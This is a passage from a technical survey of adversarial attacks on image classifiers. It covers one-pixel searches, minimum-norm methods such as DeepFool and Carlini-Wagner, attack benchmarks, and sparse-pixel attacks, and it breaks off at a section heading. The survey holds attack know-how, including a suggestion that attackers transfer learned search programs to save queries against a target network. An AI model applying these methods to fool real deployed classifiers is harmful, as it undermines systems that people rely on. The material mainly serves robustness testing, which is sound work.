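Robust accuracy is given as a range because the algorithm compares each variant with the network's own original answer, not with the true label. Network 1 changed its answer on 216 images, up to 22 of which it may have already misclassified.

Network 1 made the fewest errors on unaltered digits but has the lowest robust accuracy, wherever the true figures lie within their ranges. Choosing a network by ordinary accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the one most vulnerable to a single-pixel change. The results do not show why network 1 was more vulnerable, because there are only three networks and they differ in depth as well as window size.

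Because the search is exhaustive, the differences between the networks cannot come from a weaker search on one of them. For the 9,784 images where the search found no pixel change that altered network 1's predicted class, it proves that none exists. This proof covers the 256 grey values that an 8-bit image can store, but not the fractional values between them, which matter if earlier processing can produce them.

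A complete search also counts the variants that cause an error, so it gives the chance of an accidental error, which differential evolution cannot estimate. If 500 of a digit's 200,704 variants cause an error, a stray pixel with a random position and value has a 0.25% chance of causing one.

Nam and Kil argue that exhaustive search finds cases that existing methods overlook. That must be true in principle, but they did not run differential evolution on the same networks, so their experiment does not show how many cases that method would have missed.

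### What a search can safely skip

The complete search took about 51 hours for network 1. To shorten it, Nam and Kil looked for patterns among 3,949 vulnerable pixels. About 95% of these pixels caused an error at ten or more consecutive grey values, and about 95% had a vulnerable neighbour in the same row or column. Only 1.8% lay on the edge of the image. They therefore built a search that skips some values and positions. The table shows its results on network 1.

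| Grey values tried | Pixels tried | Vulnerable images found | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 216 | 18.3 s |
| One in 5 | All | 216 | 3.74 s |
| One in 10 | All but the outermost edge | 214 | 1.69 s |
| One in 10 | Every other row, no outermost edge | 193 | 0.85 s |
| One in 10 | Every other row and column, no outermost edge | 167 | 0.49 s |

Skipping values makes the search miss almost no vulnerable images. Any run of ten consecutive values includes one that the search tests, and an image often has several vulnerable pixels, so the search can miss one of them and still find that the image is vulnerable.

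A search that skips positions misses much more than Nam and Kil predicted. They reasoned that testing every other pixel in both directions would still catch 94.53% of the vulnerable pixels, since that share had a vulnerable neighbour. In their test, this search found only 77.3% of the vulnerable images. The prediction does not account for neighbours in the same row, which are both missed if the search skips that row.

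Nam and Kil suggest that the long runs of values arise because a pixel causes an error once its brightness passes a threshold. If every run extended to black or white, trying only those two values at each pixel would find all 216 images with 1,568 queries each. Their table gives the lengths of the runs but not where they end, so it does not show whether those two values are enough on MNIST.

The complete method is too slow for colour images. Network 1 processed about 11,000 variants a second, and at that speed testing all the one-pixel variants of a single CIFAR-10 image would take 18 days. Testing only the eight extreme colours at each pixel would take less than a second.

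### Learning which candidates to try first

Differential evolution starts from random candidates on every image, even if similar pixels caused errors on the previous hundred. *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) instead uses program synthesis, which automatically constructs a program to meet a stated goal. Here the goal is to use as few queries as possible to find a pixel that causes an error, since many attackers can make only a few thousand queries.

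A tool called OPPSLA starts with a sketch, which is a search procedure with some of its conditions left blank, and fills in the blanks for a particular classifier using a set of training images. The conditions refer to the image's pixels and the classifier's output, so one program can behave differently on different images. For example, a condition might check whether the last candidate lowered the correct class's score by more than 0.2. If it did, the program could try the neighbouring pixels next; otherwise, it could leave them until later.

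Postponing a candidate is safer than discarding it, because a program that discards candidates may throw away the only damaging pixel. A program that only reorders its candidates will eventually try all of them, so a bad condition wastes queries but causes the program to miss a failure only if the queries run out.

OPPSLA finds its conditions by a random search modelled on the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard method for exploring a large set of possibilities. In the usual form of such a search, the tool alters part of the current program and measures the average number of queries, $Q$, that the new version needs on the training images. It then adopts the new version with probability

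$$\min\left(1,\; e^{-\beta\,(Q_{\text{new}} - Q_{\text{old}})}\right).$$

The search always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a worse program. With $\beta = 0.01$, a change that raises the average number of queries from 500 to 600 has a 37% chance of acceptance, and one that raises it to 1,000 has less than a 1% chance. Accepting some bad changes lets the search reach programs that need two changes, neither of which helps alone.

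*One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* reports a success rate at least as high as that of existing attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, often with a tenth of the queries. In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) report only a threefold reduction relative to differential evolution. Both figures may be right, since the original paper claims that tenfold reductions are frequent, not that they are the average.

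Neither figure includes the queries OPPSLA makes on the training images while it builds a program. If that takes a million queries and the finished program saves 10,000 per image, the method reduces the total number of queries only after 100 images. It is therefore better suited to testing a network on thousands of images than to altering a single image.

The programs that OPPSLA builds for one network also work on others. Morshed and colleagues mention transfer from VGG-16 to ResNet18, which has a different design. An attacker could therefore build a program on their own network, which they can query without limit, and save the limited queries for the real target. Transfer also suggests that different networks share some patterns in which pixels are damaging, although Morshed and colleagues warn that the learned conditions may overfit.

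### Climbing towards the worst colour

RISOPA ("rapid imperceptible strong one-pixel attack"), a 2024 method, splits the search into choosing a position and choosing a colour. Its developers first plotted how a network's confidence in a wrong class varied with the colour of one pixel in a CIFAR-10 picture of a bird. The plots were fairly smooth, and even the most uneven had fewer than ten local peaks. A search that repeatedly steps uphill should do well on such a surface, while random mutation wastes effort.

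RISOPA chooses positions by changing each pixel as far as possible, one pixel at a time. It sets a channel to 0 if its value is 128 or more, and to 255 otherwise, so the colour (200, 90, 130) becomes (0, 255, 0). It ranks the pixels by the network's resulting confidence in the target class and keeps the top 30. On a CIFAR-10 image this takes 1,024 queries.

It then adjusts the colour of each of these pixels in up to 50 steps. Let $c_s$ be the colour after step $s$ and $p_t$ the probability of the target class. The updates are

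$$g_s = \mu\, g_{s-1} + \alpha\, \nabla_c\, p_t(c_{s-1}), \qquad c_s = c_{s-1} + g_s,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the step length and $\mu$ the momentum, the share of the previous step that carries over. Momentum helps the search cross small dips on the way to a higher peak. A single gradient describes only small changes of colour, but 50 steps can travel far, and the search can also start from the opposite extreme.

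The method has three versions. The rapid version stops at the first success, the strong version searches for the highest confidence in the wrong class, and the imperceptible version starts from the original colour and searches for the smallest change that works.

The developers class RISOPA as a black-box method, but its formula uses a gradient, which a black-box searcher cannot obtain directly. Morshed and colleagues therefore list partial access to the model as a limitation. A searcher without that access could estimate the gradient by changing each channel slightly and measuring the change in score, which would add three queries per step. A targeted search would then take up to 7,024 queries (1,024 for the ranking and 6,000 for the colours), under a fifth of the 40,000 for differential evolution.

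### How much faster, and on equal terms?

On six CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 correctly classified images for each, the strong version of RISOPA ran 4.8 times as fast as differential evolution and reached nearly the same confidence. The imperceptible version ran about 2.7 times as fast as OPA2D, with colour changes of similar size. OPA2D is an earlier method that also ranks the pixels but then uses differential evolution to choose the colours.

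These comparisons hold the quality of the result fixed but let the budget vary. Each method ran with its own settings, and the speeds cover only images on which all three methods succeeded. The speeds are measured in seconds, so they also depend on how well each method uses the hardware. A graphics processor can evaluate the 400 candidates of one generation together, whereas RISOPA must finish each colour step before starting the next. The saving in seconds may therefore differ from the saving in queries.

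The largest reported speed-up, 57 times, is for the rapid version over differential evolution in untargeted searches. Morshed and colleagues repeat this figure, but the rapid version stops at its first success, while differential evolution keeps looking for a more confident error. Much of the gap might disappear if differential evolution stopped there too.

In one test, RISOPA's imperceptible version and OPA2D each had one second to run, and RISOPA's colour changes were 9.12% smaller on average. This is a much smaller advantage than 57 times, although it measures the size of the change rather than the speed.

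All three methods succeeded on almost the same share of images. RISOPA therefore finds errors with less computation, but there is little sign that it finds errors that differential evolution would miss. Its limit of 30 pixels can also make it miss a few. In a preliminary run on LeNet, the success rate rose slightly when the search reached about the 80th pixel in the ranking.

### Larger photographs

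Ranking every pixel takes more queries on a larger image. A 224 by 224 photograph requires 50,176, one per pixel, before the search adjusts any colours. Differential evolution is limited to 40,000 queries, so it must leave some positions untried.

OPA4HR, a one-pixel method for high-resolution images from March 2026, combines momentum with finite differences, which estimate a gradient from the network's outputs. For the red value $R$ of a pixel, the estimate is

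$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial R} \approx \frac{p_t(R + h) - p_t(R)}{h},$$

where $h$ is a small change. This removes the need for access to the network's internals. Morshed and colleagues report that OPA4HR cut the number of queries by about 50.3%, with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16 as the main targets. Their summary does not name the method that served as the baseline, so the figure gives no absolute cost per photograph. Even a halving is small beside the 49-fold growth in the number of positions from a CIFAR-10 image.

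In their review, Morshed and colleagues list Nam and Kil's exhaustive search as a defence with a detection rate above 99%, but that percentage is the share of vulnerable images that the shortened search still found. They also warn against ranking methods by published success rates, because the experiments used different images, networks and settings.

Almost all of the 32 studies that Morshed and colleagues reviewed tested convolutional networks. The reviewers found virtually no standardised one-pixel tests of vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate every patch to every other. They suggest that this design may dilute the effect of one pixel, but none of the studies tested the idea systematically.

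## Finding the smallest change spread over the whole image

A one-pixel search limits how many pixels change but not how much each one changes. Another kind of search lets every pixel change and tries to minimize the size of the whole perturbation, measured by its L2 or L-infinity norm. Szegedy and colleagues posed this problem in 2013 and could only approximate its solution for a neural network. For a linear classifier, the solution is a short formula, which several later methods apply to a network one step at a time.

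### The exact answer for a linear classifier

Suppose the margin is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, $m(x) = w \cdot x + b$, and the classifier is right on $x$, so $m(x)$ is positive. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $w \cdot \delta$. It reaches the decision boundary, where the margin is zero, when $w \cdot \delta = -m(x)$.

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, $|w \cdot \delta|$ is at most $\|w\|_2 \|\delta\|_2$, so the L2 size of $\delta$ must be at least $m / \|w\|_2$. The perturbation $-m\,w / \|w\|_2^2$, which meets the boundary at a right angle, has exactly this size. For L-infinity, the most damaging change has the pattern of the fast gradient sign method, with every input moving by the same amount $s$. It lowers the margin by $s$ times the sum of the weights' magnitudes, $\|w\|_1$. The smallest changes are therefore

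$$\|\delta\|_2 = \frac{m}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \frac{m}{\|w\|_1}.$$

Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 inputs, the number in a CIFAR-10 image, with every weight equal to 0.01 and a margin of 1. The weights' magnitudes add up to 30.72, so the smallest L-infinity change is 1/30.72, or about 0.033, which is a little over 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The L2 length of the weights is $0.01 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.554, so the smallest L2 change is about 1.80. Both figures describe the same perturbation, which lowers every input by about 0.033. Changing only one input would require moving it by 100, but inputs must stay between 0 and 1.

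The smallest L2 and L-infinity changes differ when the weights differ in size. For example, if two inputs have weights of 0.3 and 0.4 and the margin is 0.1, the smallest L2 change lowers the inputs by 0.12 and 0.16, while the smallest L-infinity change lowers both by about 0.143.

Neither formula accounts for the allowed range. If half of the 3,072 inputs were already at 0, the other half would have to fall by 0.065 each, and the L2 size would rise to 2.55.

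The boundary is farther away in any direction other than the shortest one. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) gives the distance along a direction as the shortest distance divided by the cosine of the angle between that direction and the shortest one. In 3,072 dimensions, this cosine is typically 0.01 to 0.02 for a random direction, so the boundary is 50 to 100 times as far away. This fits the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, in which random noise had a weak effect.

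With more than two classes, a separate boundary divides the predicted class from each of the others, and the nearest boundary may not be the one for the class with the second-highest score. Suppose an image is classified as "cat", with "dog" scoring 0.3 lower and "truck" 1.0 lower. If the L2 length of the difference between the cat and dog weights is 0.2, and that between the cat and truck weights is 1.0, then dividing each score gap by the matching length puts the dog boundary 1.5 away and the truck boundary 1.0 away.

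### DeepFool repeats the linear step

A network's boundary is curved, but its gradients at any one image define a linear classifier that behaves almost identically close to that image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built a search on this fact. It computes the gradient of every score at the current image $x_i$, applies the linear formula to every wrong class, and picks the class $k$ whose flat boundary is nearest. Then it takes the step

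$$r_i = \frac{|f_k - f_y|}{\|\nabla f_k - \nabla f_y\|_2^2}\,(\nabla f_k - \nabla f_y),$$

which would land exactly on the boundary if the network were linear. If the label is still the same, the search computes new gradients at the new point and steps again.

How well this works depends on which way the margin curves. If the margin after moving a distance $t$ is $e^{-t} - 0.5$, which reaches zero at $t = 0.693$, the steps lead to 0.5, 0.676 and then 0.69299, all short of the boundary. DeepFool therefore multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 at the end to move the image across the boundary.

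Now suppose the margin is $0.2 - t - 10t^2$, which reaches zero at $t = 0.1$. The slope at the start is −1, so the first step has length 0.2 and lands beyond the boundary. The label has changed, so DeepFool stops and reports a distance twice the true one. It can also overestimate the distance by taking an indirect path, because each step moves toward the boundary point nearest to the current image rather than to the original. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that the method is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

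DeepFool was still much faster than the method of Szegedy and colleagues. On a NiN network for CIFAR-10, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's L2 length and took 1.1 seconds each, while the other method's averaged 2.4% and took more than 50 seconds. Perturbations from the fast gradient sign method averaged 12%, but the comparison puts that method at a disadvantage because it used one step size for the whole test set, large enough to make the network misclassify 90% of the images, and its steps are designed for L-infinity rather than L2.

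### Carlini and Wagner's penalty

Instead of stepping towards the boundary and stopping there, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, put the distance and the misclassification into one quantity and minimised their sum. For a target class $t$, their L2 search solves

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} f_i(x+\delta) - f_t(x+\delta),\; 0\Big).$$

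The second term is a penalty that disappears once the target class has the highest score. The constant $c$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the distance. If $c$ is too small, leaving the image unchanged minimizes the total. If it is too large, the early steps change the scores as fast as possible, regardless of distance. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to look for the smallest $c$ that still produces a misclassification. In their MNIST test, this choice gave a distance within 5% of that for the best $c$ in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

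To keep every pixel value in range, Carlini and Wagner set $x_i + \delta_i = \frac{1}{2}(\tanh w_i + 1)$ and search over $w_i$, which can take any real value. The result must then be rounded to the 256 levels of an image file, which can undo the misclassification when the perturbation is very small. If that happens, they change one pixel value at a time until the image is misclassified again.

Carlini and Wagner used a different penalty for L-infinity, which measures the largest change to any one value in the image. Penalising only that change makes the search go back and forth, shrinking one change while another grows. They therefore penalised every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by 10% each time all the changes fitted under it.

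On ImageNet photographs that the Inception v3 network classified correctly, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack made changes with an average L2 distance of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. Their L-infinity attack averaged an L-infinity distance of 0.004, a single brightness step. They described their attacks as never worse than earlier ones, but in their own results on CIFAR-10, the L-infinity attack needed an average change of 0.0092 to reach the nearest wrong class, while taking many small fast-gradient steps needed only 0.0078.

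The search also showed that earlier attacks had badly overestimated the distance to the decision boundary in networks trained with defensive distillation. This training method had cut those attacks' success rate from 95% to 0.5%, mainly by making the softmax outputs so extreme that their gradients rounded to zero. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the scores before the softmax in its penalty, and it succeeded on every image. The average L2 distance to a random wrong class on CIFAR-10 was 0.60 with distillation and 0.33 without, so the defence had moved the boundary a little but had mostly made it harder for earlier attacks to find.

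Their method can overestimate distances too, because gradient descent may settle in a local minimum. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured the error on an MNIST network small enough for a verifier to find the true minimum. They tested 90 cases, pairing each of ten digits with nine target classes. For L-infinity, the verifier finished on 38 cases, where the true distance averaged 0.038 and the distance found by the search averaged 0.042. The true minimum was about 12% smaller on average per case, and 30% or 40% smaller in many cases. Restarting from random points nearby helped little, since the search had usually started in the wrong direction. The verifier ran out of time on the other 52 cases, and the network had only 72 hidden units, so the error on a full-sized network could be quite different.

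### Adjusting the limit during the search

Carlini and Wagner's method is slow because it repeats the whole optimisation for each value of $c$. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, avoided this with a method called FMN. It keeps a limit $\epsilon$ on the perturbation's size and alternates between two operations:

1. Adjust the limit. Until the search finds a misclassified image, it sets $\epsilon$ to the current size of the perturbation plus the linear estimate of the remaining distance. After that, it shrinks $\epsilon$ by a small percentage whenever the current image is misclassified and enlarges it whenever the image is not.
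2. Adjust the perturbation. Take a gradient step that lowers the margin, then pull the result back inside the limit and the allowed pixel range.

If the percentage is 5%, a limit of 1.00 that causes a misclassification is lowered to 0.95. If the image is misclassified again, the limit drops to 0.90, and if 0.90 doesn't cause a misclassification, the limit goes back up to 0.95. The percentage shrinks as the search goes on, so the image crosses the boundary in smaller and smaller steps while moving along it towards a point nearer the original image. FMN often came within 10% of its final distance after 10 to 30 queries. DDN, a predecessor that works only with the L2 norm, adjusts its limit in a similar way but always scales the perturbation to the full limit.

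FMN can stop at a point where every small move along the boundary makes the perturbation longer, even though a shorter one exists elsewhere. Its result also depends on its settings. On an MNIST network trained for provable robustness, FMN found a median L2 distance of 0.94 when Pintor and colleagues tuned it for each image, but 1.56 when they used the same settings for every image. DDN found 0.79, so even the tuned median was at least 19% too high. *HO-FMN* (2024) automates the tuning.

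### Distance as a robustness score

A search at a fixed limit gives one robust accuracy. A minimum-size search gives a distance $d(x)$ for every image, and from these anyone can work out the robust accuracy at every limit:

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \text{share of images with } d(x) > \epsilon.$$

The resulting curve starts at the network's ordinary accuracy and falls as the limit grows. Like any measured robust accuracy, it is an upper bound on the true value.

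The median distance is the limit at which half of the images are misclassified. Images that the network already gets wrong count as zero, and images on which the search fails count as infinite. Suppose five images have distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7 on one network, and 0.4, 0.45, 0.48, 1.5 and 2.0 on another. At a limit of 0.5, the success rate is 60% on both, but the medians of 0.3 and 0.48 show that the second network is harder to break. A success rate is also uninformative near 0% or 100%, whereas a median always gives a size in pixel values.

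Pintor and colleagues' medians for three CIFAR-10 networks show how much the choice of measure matters. All three had undergone adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data.

| | Trained against | Median L2 distance | Median L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | L-infinity changes | 0.61 | 0.032 |
| Network B | L-infinity changes, with extra data | 0.69 | 0.040 |
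| Network C | L2 changes | 0.91 | 0.024 |

Network C is the most robust by L2 and the least robust by L-infinity.

A median is only one point on the curve. Scionis and colleagues found pairs of defences whose curves cross, so the network that is better at the usual limit is worse at a larger one. They saw only one such pair for L-infinity. They prefer to rank defences by the area under the curve, which equals the average distance if the curve extends until it reaches zero. They divide this area by the area for a hypothetical network that matches the best defence on each image.

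In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) tested whether images lie close to the decision boundary in many directions or only one, using 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. After finding the shortest perturbation that reached the boundary, they searched for the shortest one at right angles to it, then for one at right angles to both, and so on up to 50. The distance to the boundary rose slowly and smoothly with each new direction, and random mixtures of these directions usually reached the boundary at similar distances. A linear classifier with ten classes could have at most nine such directions, because it has only nine flat boundaries around each image. The network's boundary must therefore curve around the image. Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and made it flatter, which should make DeepFool's linear steps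 more accurate on such networks.

### Attacks under a common budget

Developers of new attacks have usually chosen the networks, settings and number of queries used to compare them with older ones. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 white-box attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a selection of them on four ImageNet networks. They allowed each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For attacks that normally work with a fixed limit on the size of the change, they searched for the smallest limit at which the attack succeeded.

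They scored each attack by its robust accuracy curve. An attack gets 100% if it matches, on every image, the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found, and 0% if it finds nothing within the range of the test. These are some of the scores on CIFAR-10:

| | L2 score | L-infinity score |
|---|---|---|
| APGD (repeated gradient steps of automatic length) | 92.9% | 97.5% |
| DDN | 92.9% | L2 only |
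| FMN | 90.8% | outside the top five |
| DeepFool, Foolbox version | 40.6% | 46.8% |
| Fast gradient method, one step | 37.9% | 62.9% |

DeepFool's low score is consistent with its stopping as soon as it crosses the decision boundary. In the L2 test it used only about 510 of its 2,000 passes. It was also about 13 times as fast as DDN, so it remains useful for a rough estimate. Carlini and Wagner's method scored 62.5% for L-infinity, but the limited budget put it at a disadvantage, because most versions run for many thousands of steps by default. Nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient so that its size does not determine the step length, and many shorten their steps as they go.

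The choice of software sometimes mattered as much as the choice of attack. In L2 tests on ImageNet, APGD scored 95.9% in one library and 36.2% in its developers' code, which had a different default loss function.

No attack scored 100%, so running several and keeping the smallest perturbation for each image gives a better estimate. Scionis and colleagues built such combinations and compared them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on 13 defences not used to choose the combinations. With 12,000 queries per image, their combinations scored at least as well on 12 of the 13 defences for L2 and on 10 for L-infinity, where all the differences were below one percentage point. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because AutoAttack works at one fixed limit and they had to reconstruct its curve from ten points. Both benchmarks measure attacks against the smallest perturbation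 that any attack found, so a score near 100% does not rule out errors like those the verifier exposed on MNIST.

### Sizes between L1 and L2

L2 belongs to a family of measures with a parameter $p$:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

At $p = 1$, the $L_p$ norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and as $p$ grows it approaches L-infinity. The value of $p$ determines how the smallest perturbation is spread across the inputs. For a linear classifier and $p$ above 1, each input changes in proportion to $|w_i|^{1/(p-1)}$. An input with twice the weight of another changes twice as much at $p = 2$, four times as much at $p = 1.5$ and about ten times as much at $p = 1.3$. At $p = 1$, the entire change goes to the input with the largest weight, as far as its range allows.

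The most concentrated perturbations should therefore occur at $p = 1$. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tested values of $p$ from 1 to 2 on nine kinds of network and four image collections. To make the attacks equally strong, they chose the limit for each $p$ that cut the network's accuracy to a third of its normal level. They measured how concentrated each perturbation was on a few values and how smoothly it varied across the image, since both properties may make a change harder to notice.

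Smoothness rose with $p$ and levelled off at about 1.4. Concentration peaked near 1.3 and fell steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. The best compromise was usually between 1.3 and 1.5, with convolutional networks near 1.3 and vision transformers mostly higher. The results at $p = 1$ are hard to interpret because Duhme and colleagues had to use a different attack algorithm there, and the measurements jumped between 1 and 1.01. The compromise is also based only on two formulas, since they did not ask people which perturbations they noticed.

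On adversarially trained networks, perturbations with $p$ close to 1 still altered a large share of the pixels. A small sum of changes therefore does not guarantee that few pixels change, so a search for the fewest changed pixels has to minimise their number directly.

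## Searching for a few pixels, and how networks score today

Finding a perturbation that changes at most $k$ pixels means choosing which pixels to change as well as their new colours. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so there are about 9 trillion ways to choose 5 of them and about $5 \times 10^{41}$ ways to choose 20, even before considering colours. Searches for L2 and L-infinity changes avoid this kind of choice by taking many small steps, but a set of pixels can't be changed gradually, because each pixel is either in the set or out of it. Averaging two solutions doesn't help either, because if two perturbations each change five pixels and have none in common, their average changes ten.

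Gradients are also a poor guide to the effect of repainting a whole pixel. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives a bound on the error. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the margin with respect to the three channels of pixel $i$, and let $v$ be the change to those channels. The gradient predicts that the margin will change by $g_i \cdot v$. But the gradient itself shifts as the colour changes. If it shifts by at most $\lambda_i$ per unit of distance, the true change $\Delta m$ satisfies

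$$|\Delta m - g_i \cdot v| \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_i \|v\|_2^2}{2} \;\le\; \frac{3\lambda_i}{2},$$

where the last step holds because no channel can move by more than 1. Suppose the gradient predicts that turning a black pixel white will lower the margin by 0.3. If $\lambda_i$ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.15 and the margin must fall. If $\lambda_i$ is 0.4, the error could be as large as 0.6, and the margin might rise by 0.3 instead. Moving each channel by only 8/255 would make the predicted fall 32 times smaller but the bound on the error about 1,000 times smaller, which is why gradients work much better for changes spread thinly over the image.

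In networks with rectifiers, the gradient jumps at some points, so the bound is more useful for explaining the problem than for predicting the size of the error. Partway through a search on nine CIFAR-10 networks, the measured correlation between the predicted and true effects of adding one pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. On five ImageNet networks it was between −0.21 and 0.04, so the predictions were useless or slightly misleading.

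### Early methods

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from 2016, uses gradients to estimate how strongly each input number affects the scores, changes the most influential ones and repeats. SparseFool, from 2019, treats the decision boundary as flat, as DeepFool does, but looks for the smallest sum of changes that crosses it, which tends to involve few inputs. Both methods use gradients to predict the effect of large changes, for which these predictions are least accurate.

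Croce and Hein introduced two more methods in 2019. CornerSearch tries all eight extreme colours at every pixel and then tests combinations of the most damaging changes. On an ImageNet photograph, the first stage alone takes about 400,000 queries. PGD0 takes a gradient step on the whole image, keeps the $k$ pixels that changed most and restores the rest. It often stops making progress because the step's effect may have depended on the restored pixels.

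### Random swaps

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, dropped gradients altogether. Their black-box search works as follows.

1. Choose $k$ pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour.
2. Restore some of these pixels to their original colours, and repaint the same number of other pixels in random extreme colours.
3. Run the new image through the network. Keep the swap if the loss, usually the margin, has fallen. Otherwise undo it.
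4. Repeat, swapping fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on, until the network makes an error or the queries run out.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses a simple model that helps explain why such a blind search can succeed. In the model, 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful, each lowers the margin by the same amount, and the network errs once 10 of the 20 chosen pixels are helpful. A search that swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps on average. A search that moves to a new set at every step, with no information about which pixels are helpful, succeeds at most once in about 70 million steps.

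On ImageNet, with limits of 50 pixels and 10,000 queries, Sparse-RS raised the share of photographs misclassified to 98.2% for VGG and 95.8% for ResNet-50, including those the networks already got wrong before the attack. The rates were 87.0% and 81.2% for PGD0, which had full access to the gradients, and only 42.6% and 39.6% for an adapted JSMA. With a limit of 150 pixels, Sparse-RS made VGG misclassify every photograph it had originally classified correctly, using 25 queries or fewer for half of them.

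Croce and colleagues also used the method to show that two MNIST classifiers were less robust than earlier tests had suggested. These classifiers make each prediction through a long optimisation, so finding their gradients takes too much computation. Earlier searches that changed 12 pixels had caused errors on at most 31% of images for one classifier and 28% for the other. Croce and colleagues raised these figures to 55% and 51%, though on only 100 images.

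### Gradient steps on a mask

Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, went back to gradients but separated the choice of pixels from the choice of colours. They write the perturbation as $\delta = p \odot m$, where $p$ holds a colour change for every pixel and $m$ is a mask with a 1 at each pixel that actually changes and a 0 elsewhere. A gradient cannot adjust a mask of zeros and ones, so the search keeps a continuous score for each pixel and sets the mask to 1 for the $k$ highest scores. Each step does three things:

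1. It moves the colour changes in $p$ by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the network's error.
2. It moves the pixel scores along their own gradient.
3. It rebuilds the mask from the new scores.

The search accepts every step, even one that doesn't increase the network's error. Small changes in the scores often leave the top $k$ pixels the same, so the search draws new random scores if the mask stays unchanged for three steps in a row.

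The attack has two versions, and neither is stronger on every network. The projected version refines the current choice by updating colours only at the pixels in the mask. The unprojected version updates colours everywhere, so a pixel that enters the mask later already has a damaging colour.

Zhong and Liu therefore combined both versions with Sparse-RS in an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack. The three attacks run in turn, each for up to 10,000 steps and only on the images that the previous ones failed to break. An image counts as broken if any of the three succeeds. The benefit of combining them is clearest where one attack fails badly. On two networks trained against sparse-PGD itself, the better version of sparse-PGD left 75% and 81% of images unbroken, compared with 35% and 61% for Sparse-RS. On an ImageNet transformer, Sparse-RS did worse, leaving 40.3% unbroken at 50 pixels, compared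 with 30.5% for projected sparse-PGD.

In Zhong and Liu's tests, one CIFAR-10 network's robustness score depended heavily on the search used. The network classified 87.4% of unaltered images correctly. With a budget of 20 pixels, its measured robust accuracy was 52.6% against SparseFool, 26.7% against CornerSearch, 25.2% against PGD0, 6.1% against Sparse-RS and 5.3% against the ensemble. SparseFool was the weakest attack partly because it doesn't strictly enforce a pixel limit, and many of its solutions exceed the budget and don't count.

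### Searching for the fewest changes

Sparse-RS and sparse-PGD are fixed-budget attacks, which use all $k$ allowed pixels to try to cause any error. Other attacks, such as DeepFool and FMN, try to find the smallest perturbation that causes an error, which here means the fewest changes. Finding the true minimum is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case.

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count of changes with a smooth function that a gradient can reduce:

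$$\|\delta\|_0 \approx \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001.$$

A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to this sum, almost a full count, while a change of 0.01 adds only 0.09. The search minimises the sum, divided by the number of inputs, plus a penalty that disappears once the network misclassifies the image. This alone tends to leave tiny changes at every input, so after each step the search resets every change below a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the image is misclassified and falls otherwise. The search returns the misclassified image with the fewest changes.

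On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, σ-zero needed to change a median of 11 channel values (not pixels) per image. The closest rival needed to change 16 and took six times as long. Both medians include images that the network already misclassified, which need no changes.

Cinà and colleagues also found that σ-zero beat fixed-budget attacks in 17 of 18 comparisons. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports the opposite when the budget is counted in pixels. With a budget of 20 pixels, σ-zero failed to break 19% to 37% of images on nine CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 5% to 14% for sparse-AutoAttack. The tests also differ in the number of steps (1,000 in the main σ-zero tests and 10,000 in the later ones), but whether channel values or pixels are counted probably matters a great deal. Minimising the number of changed channel values favours changing one channel in many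 pixels, whereas a pixel budget favours changing every channel in a few pixels.

Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, measured this effect on a small CIFAR-10 network. Their search changed an average of 14 channel values across 10 pixels when it minimised the number of values changed, and 18 values across 6 pixels when it minimised the number of pixels changed.

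The pixel-by-pixel search in *GreedyPixel* puts a less direct limit on the number of pixels changed. It takes pixels in order of gradient size, tries all eight extreme changes at each and stops when the network misclassifies the image. It succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image tested, with an average of 318 queries. At eight queries per pixel, it visited about 40 pixels per image, while the rival method in that comparison could change only 10. When *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* limited GreedyPixel to its 10 highest-ranked pixels, the attack, which cannot replace a badly ranked pixel with a better one, failed on 36.8% of images against a standard network.

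### Keeping the changed pixels together

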